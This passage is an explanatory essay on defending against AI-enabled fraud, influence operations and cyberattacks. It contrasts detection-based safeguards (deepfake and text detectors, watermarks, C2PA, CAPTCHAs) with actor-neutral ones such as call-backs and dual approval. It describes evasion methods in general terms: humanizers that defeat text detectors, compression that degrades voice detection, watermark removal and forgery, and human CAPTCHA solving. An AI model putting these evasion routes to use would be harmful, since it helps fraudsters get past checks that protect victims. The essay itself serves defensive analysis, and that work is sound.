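# Designing defenses against AI misuse that work without knowing AI was involved

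## What does it mean for a defence not to depend on whether AI was used?

People misuse artificial intelligence to clone voices for fraud, write propaganda under false names and break into computers. Some defences act only if they detect that an AI wrote the message or ran the attack. Others restrict the action itself, for example by capping the sum one employee can send, and work the same way whether the attacker is a human, an AI system or both together. Many of these defences are older than current AI. AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay arguing that defences belong where attackers use AI output, gives the examples of email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which have both been around for a couple of decades.

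### Three callers

Suppose that an employee in a company's accounts department answers the phone late on a Friday. The caller gives the finance director's name, explains that a supplier will abandon a deal unless £240,000 arrives within the hour, and reads out the account details. Here are three versions of that call:

- Caller A is a con artist who imitates the director in his own voice.
- Caller B is software that speaks in a clone of the director's voice.
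- Caller C is a con artist who also speaks in his own voice, but reads out lines that a language model writes for him as the conversation goes on.

The company owns a deepfake detector. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes a research challenge in which teams compete to build such tools. In one track, entries score each recording to separate "bona fide" speech, which comes from a human speaker, from "spoofed" speech, which a computer has synthesised or converted. Caller B should score as spoofed. Callers A and C are people talking into a telephone, so a perfect detector would correctly pass them both.

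Speaker verification, which compares a voice with a stored sample of the real person's, has roughly the opposite weakness. *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2021) explains that these systems are very good at rejecting a "zero-effort" impostor, who claims to be the victim but speaks normally. They also resist human mimics, who tend to exaggerate the mannerisms that people hear and neglect the finer spectral features that the software measures. They are much worse at rejecting cloned speech. The verification system that the ASVspoof organisers used had an equal error rate (the rate at the setting where wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally common) of 5% at telling the right human from the wrong one, and far higher rates under spoofing attacks. For this reason the challenge's other track scores systems on genuine speakers, human impostors and spoofs together.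 A company that wants to judge callers by voice needs to tell the right person from other people and also to recognise machine-made speech.

The employee could also call back. J.P. Morgan advises its business clients to confirm payment instructions by calling a number from their own records, never one that came with the request. So the employee hangs up, finds the director's number in the company directory and calls it. The director has never heard of the supplier, and that stops the payment whether A, B or C was on the line.

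A fourth caller is the real director, who lost her voice after surgery and now speaks through a synthetic copy of it. The detector flags her. The call back reaches her on the stored number, she confirms the payment, and the money goes out.

A call back fails if a criminal has taken over the director's phone or earlier persuaded a clerk to change the stored number, because the criminal will answer and confirm the request. The second risk is why J.P. Morgan also tells firms never to update contact details on the basis of an inbound call. Both failures would let through A, B and C alike, so a defence can treat every attacker the same and still work poorly.

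Official advice often mixes the two approaches. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) tells people to listen closely to tone and word choice for signs of a cloned voice, though it also says that AI-generated content is now often difficult to identify. It also tells them to find a number for the person independently and ring it, and to agree on a secret word with their families.

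### Two meanings of attribution

Security specialists use "attribution" to mean finding out who is responsible for an attack. Finding out whether an AI was involved is a separate question, so it needs a separate name. *AI attribution* means finding out whether an AI produced a piece of content or carried out an action. *Identity attribution* means finding out which person or organisation is responsible for an action, whatever tools they used.

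Working out who is responsible for an attack is complicated even without AI. Herbert Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* works through an invented attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a machine in Arkansas whose 84-year-old owner knows nothing about it. A Chinese citizen in Greece controls the machine. He belongs to a Russian crime group, and its head recently had dinner with a friend in the Russian security service who complained about something going on at the San Francisco site. Lin distinguishes between the machine, the person who pressed the keys, and the party ultimately responsible. Which of them matters depends on what the person asking wants to do. Someone trying to stop the traffic may need to identify only the machine, while a government considering sanctions needs to know about the friend in the security service.

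If George, in Lin's story, had used a language model to write his intrusion code, proving this would not help an investigator find Sergey or Ivan. The investigator could also prove Ivan's involvement without learning anything about the code.

AI attribution is also separate from the question of whether something is true or harmful. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, built this into an experiment. Their 1,054 participants judged news texts on two independent scales, one running from human to machine and the other from legitimate to fake. All four combinations are possible, since people write hoaxes and machines write accurate summaries. (The participants could not reliably tell the machine's texts from the human ones.)

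Caller C shows why the question of whether AI was used often needs more than a yes or no answer. He is a *hybrid actor*, meaning a person and one or more AI systems working together, with the share of each unknown to the defender. Real schemes also combine people and AI. In July 2026, the FBI described criminals who pose as FBI staff to rob fraud victims a second time, and who also use AI-generated videos and fake websites.

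Such mixtures also make the statistics hard to interpret. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that 22,364 of the complaints the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received in 2025 referred to AI. Those complaints involved losses of more than $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion reported in total. The figures depend on someone having noticed AI and mentioned it, which a victim of caller C would have had no reason to do.

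### Kinds of safeguard

An *attribution-dependent safeguard*, such as the deepfake detector, is a defence that works only if someone or something correctly recognises that AI was involved. An *actor-neutral safeguard*, such as the call back, is a defence whose rule gives the same result whether a human, an AI or both are acting. A company can use both kinds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists content detection among the tools for use after an AI system's release. It notes that individual safeguards have limits and that layers of them may be necessary.

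Actor-neutral safeguards differ in what triggers them. An *outcome-based safeguard* responds to a harm or result. For example, banks may have a duty to refund customers who fall for *authorised push payment (APP) fraud*, in which a criminal tricks the victim into making the transfer. The duty begins once the money is gone, and the refund is the same whether or not the criminal used AI. A *process-based safeguard* governs the steps that an action must pass through. For example, U.S. Bank advises firms to arrange payments so that no single person can request, approve and execute a transfer. It adds that firms should guard against both conventional and high-tech voice scams.

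U.S. Bank's second approver is also a *structural rule*, a fixed feature of a system that limits what any single actor can do. Spending caps and compulsory delays are other examples. A *rate limit* caps how many actions an account, person or device may take in a given time.

The terms *content provenance* and *provenance of actions* are easy to confuse. Content provenance is verifiable evidence of how someone made and edited a text, image or recording, such as the digital signature a camera attaches to a photograph. Provenance of actions is verifiable evidence of who authorised an action and with what authority. A signed recording of the director's voice has content provenance. A payment order has provenance of actions if it carries her approval and proof that her role allows her to approve that amount, even if an AI assistant drafted the whole order.

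### The substitution test

A simple test shows which side of the line a safeguard falls on. Keep the action fixed, swap the actor between a human, an AI and a hybrid, and see whether the rule's answer changes. In symbols, a rule *R* is actor-neutral if

*R*(human, *x*) = *R*(AI, *x*) = *R*(hybrid, *x*)

for every action *x* that it covers.

The hard part is deciding what to include in *x*. If *x* includes every detail of the sound, the test rules nothing out, and even a deepfake detector passes because it gives identical audio files identical scores wherever they came from. So *x* has to include what the actor is doing (the request, the amount, the payee, the claim to authority) and exclude the traces that particular kinds of actor leave, such as accent, phrasing or digital artefacts. The call back passes because it doesn't use those traces, but it is harder to tell whether other safeguards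 do.

A spam filter can come to depend on whether AI was used even if nobody designed it to detect AI. Suppose its training emails are labelled only "spam" or "not spam", but most of the AI-written ones are spam. The filter may then learn to penalise a machine-like style. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, found this effect in fake news classifiers. They trained the classifiers on real news by humans, fake news by humans and fake news by ChatGPT, so every machine-written article in the training set was false. In a collection of celebrity news, one classifier, RoBERTa-Large, correctly passed 81% of real articles by humans but only 24% of real articles paraphrased by ChatGPT. After the researchers added paraphrased real news to the training data, it passed 91% of the paraphrased articles, and the share of human-written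 fakes it caught rose from 78% to 84%. These figures come from 2023 models classifying news, so they do not carry over to email, but a spam filter could learn the same bias and send a shopkeeper's invoices to junk because she had a chatbot polish them.

The opposite error is also possible. In *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024), Gmail's and Proofpoint's filters caught fewer phishing emails after a language model reworded them.

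*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, 2025) comes close to running the substitution test on email. The study took 3,300 real emails, used a language model to write six variants of each with the same intent, and had two other models sort all 23,100 messages into phishing, spam and valid. Depending on the model and how much information it received, it classified all seven versions correctly for between 53% and 63% of the originals. For some of the others it got all seven wrong, which is still consistent, but for between 22% and 32% of the originals it was right about some versions and wrong about others. The variants also differed in length and in the organisations they named, so this inconsistency cannot all be attributed to AI authorship. Both models were more consistent when they could see the sender, links and attachment names as well as the text, as one would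 expect if facts about the action are a firmer basis for a decision than wording is. A spam filter is meant to judge email the same way whether or not AI wrote it, but only measurement can show whether it does.

A ban on undeclared bots is attribution-dependent by design. California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it unlawful to use a bot to communicate with someone in the state while intending to mislead them about its artificial identity, if the purpose is to deceive them about the content so as to promote a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who discloses the bot is not liable under the section. If paid typists sent the same deceptive messages, the section would not apply, although other laws on deception might. If a worker pasted in replies drafted by a model, a court would first have to decide whether anyone was "using a bot" at all. This dependence is not a defect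 if the law's purpose is to let people know when they are talking to a machine, but it makes the law a weak tool against deception as such.

The last case is a rule that a named person must answer for each account on a platform. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, discusses a version in which a platform ties a post to the human who publishes it and so to that person's reputation. The rule passes the test because compliance depends only on whether a named person has signed for the account. An AI agent can therefore run a compliant account unattended, while a human who runs an account anonymously breaks the rule. The rule relies heavily on identity attribution and doesn't use AI attribution. Its difficulties are practical. Rescorla points out that most platforms make no real attempt to verify who their users are, and that changing this would require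 significant changes to the internet's infrastructure.

This case also shows a limit of the test, which applies to one action at a time. A rule may treat every actor the same on each account and still fail if someone can easily create ten thousand plausible account holders. Security researchers call this a *Sybil attack*, in which an attacker defeats a per-identity rule by creating many identities. A safeguard can therefore pass the substitution test and still rely on an unstated assumption about how much effort an attacker can put in.

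### Fraud, influence operations and cyberattack

What counts as harm, and who is in a position to prevent it, differs between the three main areas of misuse.

In fraud, the harm is money or valuable data that a victim gives up because of a deception. This harm is comparatively easy to count. According to the FBI, reported US losses in 2025 were $8.6 billion for investment fraud and $3 billion for business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment. Business email compromise is the category closest to the three callers. Banks, payment companies, employers and the victims themselves do most of the defending.

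An *influence operation* is a coordinated effort to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. Its harm is harder to define because each message may be lawful and even true, and the only deception may be about who is speaking or how many people hold the view. Rescorla's example is a bot farm that fills a social network with apparently "grassroots" posts. The main defenders are the platforms, with help from election authorities and journalists.

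Lin describes a cyberattack as foul play that makes a computer system behave in a way it should not. The effects range from a deleted spreadsheet to a car that does not respond to its brake pedal. The organisations that run the systems defend them, and so do the people who write and repair the software, including the maintainers of widely used open-source projects. Rescorla notes that many of these maintainers work on extremely limited budgets.

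## How reliably can anyone tell that AI was used?

Detectors of AI content do well on unaltered output from AI systems like those in their training data. They do much worse on compressed audio, paraphrased text and the output of newer systems, the kinds of material fraudsters and propagandists tend to produce. Defenders have three other ways to look for AI involvement: watermarks that a generator hides in its output, signed records of how a file was made, and puzzles meant to be easy for people but hard for machines.

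### Text

A text detector gives a passage a score and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Some detectors are classifiers, which are models trained on human and machine texts to tell them apart. Others use a language model to measure how predictable each word is from the words before it. Language models tend to produce likely words, so a very predictable passage looks machine-made. Both kinds measure how much a passage resembles typical machine writing, which is only indirect evidence of who wrote it.

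*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 642 academic abstracts. About half dated from 2013 to 2015, before chatbots could have helped write them. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, write several new versions of each abstract, from a light rewrite to a fresh abstract based on the article. They then ran everything through a "humanizer", a commercial tool that rewrites text to get it past detectors.

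| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts, 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% |
| Original abstracts, 2023–2025 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Light AI rewrites of the 2023–2025 abstracts | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| New AI abstracts written from the 2023–2025 articles | 97.3% | 85.1% |
| All AI versions from 2023–2025, after the humanizer | 3.4% | 3.9% |

The top row is good evidence for the detectors, which wrongly flagged none of the 306 older abstracts. The second row is harder to interpret because some of the recent authors may have used AI. Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts but only 2% of recent chemistry abstracts. Across originals and rewrites combined, scores rose with the share of long words and academic vocabulary. Theologians may use chatbots more than chemists do, or their prose may be more like a chatbot's, but the data can't separate these explanations.

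The bottom rows show that an honest writer who asks a chatbot to polish her own work is much more likely to be flagged than someone who has it write the whole piece and then pays for a humanizer. The study used published abstracts, and its "light" rewrites went further than grammar correction, so the exact rates may not hold for student essays. Karr and colleagues worry especially about people who use AI to translate or tidy up their English.

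Even a small error rate produces many false accusations. Vendors advertise rates below 1%, but at 1% a university that checks 50,000 human-written essays a year would wrongly flag 500 of them. Karr and colleagues recommend that universities never treat a detector's score as proof by itself and also look at drafts, revision histories and the author's explanation of the work.

*Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) partly explains what the detectors pick up. A base model has only learned to continue text, while a chatbot is trained further to follow instructions. GPTZero and Pangram often judged text from base models to be overwhelmingly human, but not text from the chatbot versions of the same models. The researchers conclude that the detectors mostly track traces of the instruction training and the local context. If so, the detectors respond to a style of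 writing that some people also use and that is missing from some AI text.

### A mathematical limit, and a way round it

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan and colleagues proved that no detector can do better than a limit set by how much machine text and human text overlap:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much machine and human text differ. It is the largest gap, across all sets of possible passages, between the chance that a machine's text falls in the set and the chance that a person's does. TV is 0 if machines and people write exactly alike and 1 if they never write the same passage.

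The formula follows from two limits on a detector's rate of correct flags. At any threshold, the flagged passages form a set, so the rate of correct flags can exceed the rate of false flags by at most TV, and it can't exceed 100%. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots correct flags against false ones, and the right-hand side of the formula is the area under the highest curve that those two limits allow.

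If TV is 0.2, the limit on AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. Given one machine text and one human text, even the best possible detector would then rate the human text as more likely to be machine-written about a third of the time. TV would have to be almost 0.7 for any detector to reach an AUROC of 0.95.

The theorem doesn't give a value for TV in practice, but it can be used to calculate a lower bound from a detector's AUROC. Pangram reached an AUROC of 0.98 at separating lightly rewritten abstracts from the 2013–2015 originals, which implies a TV of at least about 0.8 for that collection. So there is plenty to detect in ordinary chatbot prose. But TV may fall as models imitate people better, or as someone paraphrases their output. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) tested five detectors on human text and on AI-styled rewrites by current models, and only one had an AUROC above 0.8. Weak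 results like these don't prove that TV is low, since better detectors may exist.

Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that a defender often has many texts from the same source, and that small differences add up across them unless machines and people write exactly alike. Suppose that 60% of a machine's posts have some feature and 40% of a person's posts do. One post is weak evidence of which wrote it. In 100 posts, a machine averages 60 with the feature and a person averages 40, and the machine's count is higher more than 99% of the time. With 25 posts, the figure is about 93%. The number of texts needed grows roughly with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between machine and human writing, so halving TV quadruples the number needed.

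The argument assumes that the texts are independent samples from one source. A social network with an account's entire history may come close to meeting those assumptions, but the employee who takes one call on a Friday night doesn't. An account on which a person and a model take turns would partly meet them.

### Voice and video

A voice detector compares a recording with the real and synthetic speech in its training data. It measures how the recording's energy is spread across frequencies, or uses features that a neural network has learned. Video detectors look for traces of synthesis in single frames or in the changes between consecutive frames.

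Deepfake detectors have often scored close to perfect on academic test sets. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people encountered in 2024 and suspected were fake. The AUROC of open-source detectors fell by 45% to 50% on average. AASIST, an audio detector that scored 1.00 on its original test, scored 0.43, which is worse than guessing. Commercial products did better. The most accurate got 89% right on audio, 82% on images and 78% on video.

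The researchers sometimes used commercial detectors' verdicts to help decide whether an audio clip was fake, which probably inflated the 89%. But users often submitted material because they couldn't judge it themselves, so the collection was probably harder to classify than everyday traffic. Even after the researchers retrained the audio detectors on part of the collection, background music raised the rate of missed fakes by 26%.

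AI-generated speech is harder to detect over the telephone because codecs, which compress speech for transmission, discard some of the detail that detectors use. Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, tested a simple detector that uses 36 acoustic features. Its equal error rate rose from 9.5% to 23.5% when the test audio had passed through codecs that were not in the training data. With only the four most stable features, the rate rose less, from 17.0% to 22.9%. Neural detectors are more accurate than either version but have the same weakness. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, found more errors at lower bitrates across several codecs and detectors. With two of the codecs, the main effect was that detectors had more trouble recognising genuine speech.

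Newer codecs may make this worse. A neural codec sends a compact code, and a neural network rebuilds the speech at the other end, so an honest caller's voice also arrives partly synthesised. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that detection accuracy falls moderately with conventional compression such as MP3 and more severely with neural codecs.

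The best recent result for voice detectors is in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026). The paper's own detector was right 94.5% of the time on a mixture of real clips and fakes from 138 voice systems, but only 84% of the time on fakes from the family of generators that includes many of the leading open models. The clips came from published collections and the detector's training data was partly public, so the clips may resemble that data more than a new attacker's fakes would. Müller works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices.

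The study's 1,768 human listeners did much worse. They recognised 71% of the fakes, about the same as listeners in a similar 2021 study, but only 64% of the real clips, down from 73%. People have apparently become more suspicious of everything they hear, so a listener who follows the FBI's advice to listen closely for signs of a cloned voice may well reject a real colleague.

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine published video detectors on 2,420 clips of people speaking in public, generated with seven recent models, and 271 real ones. All nine detectors had been trained on an older collection of face manipulations. The highest AUROC was 0.70, and a detector that had reached 0.94 on an earlier benchmark scored 0.50, which is chance. Human volunteers, mostly students who watched five-second clips without sound, caught 53% of the fakes and recognised 76% of the real videos.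 They couldn't tell the clips from one generator, which worked from the first frame of a real video, apart from real ones. They called its clips fake 25% of the time and real clips fake 24% of the time. Three of the detectors did fairly well on that generator, with AUROCs of about 0.8, so they must be using traces that people can't see.

Much of the failure came from old training data. After retraining on clips from one open-source generator, the best detector scored at least 0.93 on three of the four commercial generators, none of which it had seen. But it remained at 0.70 on the fourth, and retraining on either of two other generators gave little or no improvement on average. *Can Current Detectors Catch Face-to-Voice Deepfake Attacks?* (2025) found a similar trade-off in audio, where detectors adapted quickly to a system that creates a voice from a face but often became worse at catching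 other unfamiliar methods.

*Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz, 2025) calls the general problem "coverage debt". Ten codecs, ten kinds of microphone and ten voice generators make 1,000 combinations, and an eleventh codec adds another 100. Developers can't collect recordings fast enough to cover them all. An attacker can look for a combination they missed, so a detector's security depends on its worst performance, but benchmarks usually report the average.

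### From accuracy to false alarms

Suppose a bank receives 100,000 calls, of which 100 use a cloned voice. Its detector catches 95% of the cloned calls and wrongly flags 2% of genuine ones, which would be a strong result on telephone audio.

- The detector catches 95 of the 100 clones and misses 5.
- It also flags 2% of the other 99,900 calls, which is 1,998 false alarms.
- Of the 2,093 alarms, 95 are right, or about 4.5%.

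Genuine callers outnumber clones by almost a thousand to one, so more than 95% of the alarms are false. If the false alarm rate fell to 0.1%, the bank would have about 100 false alarms, and roughly half of all alarms would be right. If both error rates were 23.5%, as they were for Sukhdeve and colleagues' 36-feature detector on compressed audio, only about one alarm in 300 would be right.

The same detector is much more useful on calls that are already suspicious. If staff pick out 200 calls and half of them are cloned, it will raise 95 correct alarms and 2 false ones. The bank's response to an alarm also matters, because it might be able to make 2,000 extra calls back, but it can't lock 2,000 honest customers out of their accounts.

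### Watermarks

A watermark makes machine output different from human output on purpose. In terms of the formula, it increases TV.

In one well-known text watermark, the generator uses a secret key and the preceding words to split its vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half before each word, then chooses green words more often. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can repeat the splits and count the green words. A person who writes 200 words will use about 100 green ones by chance, and would reach 140 less than once in ten million passages. Watermarks for images and audio work similarly, with a faint pattern spread across the pixels or the sound wave.

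Watermarks have an advantage over ordinary detectors because the developer can calculate the false alarm rate in advance and make it tiny. But a twelve-word text message is too short to test reliably, and a passage with only one natural wording, such as a list of account details, gives the generator little room to choose words that carry the watermark. Each company also has its own key, so someone with a suspicious text may have to check it with several companies.

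The bigger weakness is that watermarks need the cooperation of whoever runs the generator. Rescorla points out that sophisticated users can turn to open models, which they can run themselves without anyone constraining the models' behaviour. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) warns that fairly simple processing can remove or degrade watermarks, and that people can also forge them. Someone could, for example, add an AI watermark to a genuine recording to discredit it. A watermark is therefore good evidence of AI use, though not proof, and the absence of one is very weak evidence of human work.

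### Signed records

C2PA, a technical standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, takes a different approach. It attaches a signed history to a file, which is a form of content provenance. It works as follows:

1. A camera or an editing program calculates a hash of the content, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content.
2. It writes a record that contains the hash and some statements, such as the time, the device, the edits and whether an AI system generated the content.
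3. It signs the record with a secret cryptographic key and attaches a certificate that identifies the key's owner.
4. If another program later edits the file, it adds its own signed record, which refers back to the earlier one.
5. The viewer's software recalculates the hash, checks the signatures and looks up the certificate in a list of trusted issuers.

A valid signature shows that the key's owner vouched for the record and that nobody has changed the content since. It can't show that the record is true. A camera that signs its photographs will also sign one of a fake picture on a screen, and someone who steals a key can sign anything. The records are also easy to lose, because screenshots don't keep them and many websites strip them from uploaded files. Most genuine photographs never had a record, so a missing one is almost no evidence of whether AI was used.

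For these reasons, C2PA is better at supporting honest content than at exposing fakes. A newspaper can use it to prove that a photograph came from its own photographer. Rescorla finds this use the most promising and suggests that better ways to show where legitimate content came from might reduce the risk from AI-generated disinformation. None of this helps the employee on the telephone, because an ordinary call has no signed file to check.

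### Tests to tell people from machines

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that a visitor must solve before a website lets them open an account or post a comment. The site generates a task, such as picking out the pictures that contain a bus, and checks the answer. Many versions also check behavior such as mouse movements. The method depends on finding tasks that almost all people can do and machines can't.

Fewer and fewer tasks separate people from AI agents. In December 2025, an AI agent tested in *AgentBay* (2025) still failed 36% of its attempts at CAPTCHAs. In February 2026, *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) reported that current CAPTCHAs fail to distinguish people from agents that can reason through a task. It proposes 27 new formats built around puzzles that people solve by intuition and agents tend to overthink.

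*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent estimate of the gap that remains. It contains 544 questions that most people should find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, each built from a question that at least one of five leading models had got wrong in spring 2026. The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, the average fell to 85.8%. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text.

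The single-try figure is the more relevant one for websites, which usually let a visitor who fails try again, although the exam isn't a CAPTCHA. A model that passes 96% of the time on questions chosen to be hard for machines will get through very quickly. A site could exploit the model's inconsistency by requiring a long run of correct answers, but people make mistakes too. If a model gets each puzzle right 97% of the time and a tired person 95%, and mistakes are independent, the model will complete a run of ten 74% of the time and the person only 60%.

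An attacker can get past even a stronger CAPTCHA by paying people to solve it and then handing the open session to software. At best, a correct answer shows that a person was present for a few seconds, so it is little help in detecting attackers who combine human work with automation.

### What European law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act makes some of these techniques compulsory. Its main duties on marking and disclosure are:

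- Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must make sure that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that software can recognise it as AI-made. The marks must be effective and robust as far as is technically feasible. Tools that only assist with standard editing, or that don't substantially change what the user put in, are exempt.
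- Organisations that use AI to create a deepfake must disclose this, with a lighter duty for evidently artistic or satirical work.
- Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose this too, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

The article has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, extended the deadline only for machine-readable marks, giving providers whose generators were already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to add them.

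These rules should make AI use more visible among companies that obey the law, though a label won't necessarily change what readers believe. They will do less to expose misuse. The disclosure duties for deepfakes and published text don't cover people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, and a con artist who is covered can ignore them. Caller C's language model may mark every line it writes for him, but the employee hears only a man reading aloud. As marks become common, people may also start to assume that unmarked content is human-made, when it may have come from an open model with no watermark or lost its marks.

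## Does knowing that AI was used show whether to stop something?

Detectors, watermarks and labels help a defender only if learning that AI was involved changes what the defender should do. Several writers on AI policy doubt that it usually does. Put together, their points make an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Defenders often can't detect AI use.
2. When they can, it tells them little about whether a message or action is harmful.
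3. People and AI systems commit much misuse together, so "was it AI?" often has no clear answer.
4. The same act does the same harm whoever or whatever carries it out.
5. Defences should therefore respond to what someone does and the harm that follows, whether or not AI was involved.

Current detectors make enough errors on compressed audio, paraphrased text and the output of newer systems to support the claim that AI use often goes undetected. But even an imperfect detector can make attackers work harder. *AI Sends Global Crime Syndicates into Fraud Nirvana* (Seals, 2026) reports on a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 by Eric Huber, who tracks fraud gangs for TD Bank. Huber demonstrated ProKYC, a kit for opening accounts under invented identities with a forged passport and a deepfaked video of the supposed customer. The basic version works less well now that companies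 look for deepfakes, so newer versions add fake photographs of the customer holding the passport and false location data in the image files.

Detectors may win this race one day, so the rest of the argument shouldn't depend on their failing.

### What a perfect detector would add

Suppose a company receives 100,000 messages, 100 (0.1%) of which are scams. AI helped write 70% of the scams and 40% of the honest messages. The company's detector always correctly identifies whether AI was used.

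- The detector flags 70 scams.
- It also correctly flags 40% of the 99,900 honest messages, which is 39,960.
- Of the 40,030 flagged messages, 70 are scams, or about 0.175%.

Learning that AI was used raises the chance of a scam from 0.1% to 0.175%. If the company blocked every flagged message, it would lose about 570 honest messages for each scam it stopped, and 30 scams would still get through.

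The general rule is easiest to state in odds, the number of scams for each honest message:

odds after = odds before × (share of scams that use AI ÷ share of honest messages that use AI)

Here the fraction is 70/40, or 1.75. Even if every scam used AI, it would rise only to 100/40, or 2.5, and the chance that a flagged message was a scam would be 0.25%. How often honest people use AI therefore matters most. The next table varies that rate and keeps everything else the same.

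| Honest messages that use AI | Chance that a message using AI is a scam |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.08% |
| 70% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 0.175% |
| 10% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 6.5% |
| 0.1% | 41% |
| 0.01% | 88% |

If 70% of honest messages use AI, knowing that a message used AI doesn't help the company judge whether it is a scam. Above 70%, AI use is slight evidence that the message is honest. A message that used AI is more likely than not to be a scam only if fewer than about one in 1,400 honest messages use AI.

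Facts about the request can be much more informative. Suppose that 60% of scams ask for a payment to an unfamiliar account, but only 0.2% of honest messages do. About 260 messages would make such a request, and 60 of them (23%) would be scams. If AI use is as common in these scams and honest messages as in the others, learning that a message used AI would raise the figure to 34%. That helps, but a company that would call the sender back at 34% should probably do so at 23% too.

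These percentages are invented, but there is reason to expect a small fraction for ordinary text. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that phishing emails "are just regular emails". An email about an urgent project deadline becomes an attack because of the web page or attachment it leads to, and the language model that drafted the email has no access to that content. They make a similar point about propaganda. According to research they cite, true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times more than false information did. A propagandist can therefore ask a model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context separately.

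The claim is much weaker for cloned voices. Very few honest callers use a synthetic copy of a colleague's voice, so the bottom rows of the table may be realistic for such calls. If they are, a perfect detector would provide strong evidence of fraud, though it would still miss a human mimic and flag the director who lost her voice after surgery.

Sometimes using AI is itself the offence, as when a student hands in a chatbot's essay on a course that forbids it. A perfect detector would then come close to establishing whether the student broke the rule.

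### The software in the scam compounds

The software that Huber showed at Black Hat is a good example of fraud that combines human labor and AI. *Research reveals how criminal gangs are using AI to improve financial scams* (Witts, 2026) describes tools that gangs use for "pig-butchering", in which a scammer gradually builds a relationship with someone and then persuades them to make a fake investment. These scams cost Americans at least $7.2 billion in 2025. The gangs hold thousands of trafficked workers in compounds in countries such as Cambodia and Myanmar.

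One app, Editone, drafts replies for a worker to send. The worker loads the victim's profile and an invented persona to make the replies more convincing. The app can also clone voices. Translation software helps workers who may speak only one or two languages. A third program, similar to a sales team's customer database, tracks how far each victim has got through the fraud and sets daily contact targets. Workers who miss the targets face punishment. Huber stressed that the tools "help some poor person do the scamming" rather than automate it.

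Over six weeks of messaging a victim, one of these workers might type one message himself, send another exactly as the app drafted it, edit a third and run a fourth through the translator. A perfect detector might give a different result for each message, but none of those results would help the victim's bank decide whether to delay a $50,000 transfer to an investment site that opened last month.

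A company that knows AI was involved still has to work out who is misusing it. In August 2026, TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI had banned accounts belonging to an operation in Poipet, Cambodia. The group used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and police impersonation scams. Everyone who uses ChatGPT is using AI, so OpenAI had to distinguish the scammers from other customers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this is much easier afterwards than one request at a time, because an account may have made hundreds of queries and an attack that has already happened can reveal their purpose.

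Hacking has similar mixtures. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an attacker the security company found inside a customer's network in May 2026. The attacker was running around a dozen AI agents that wrote malware and tested it against security products, and later used the results to deploy ransomware and steal data. Sophos says the techniques themselves weren't new.

These individual cases don't show what share of misuse is hybrid. Other reporting suggests that criminals are mostly adding AI to businesses they already run. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, found that scam compounds are rapidly adopting easily obtained AI tools. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI-as-a-service* that criminals are sharing prompts, tools and access to industrialise existing kinds of fraud more than they are developing sophisticated AI of their own. Full automation may become more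 common as AI agents improve. It would then be easier to tell whether a case counts as AI misuse, but the bank would still have the same reasons to delay the transfer.

### One theft and the total harm

Someone who sends £240,000 to a criminal loses £240,000 whether the voice on the phone was real or cloned. The claim that the harm is the same is true of a single theft, but it can be badly wrong about the total, which depends on three things:

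total harm = number of attempts × success rate × average loss

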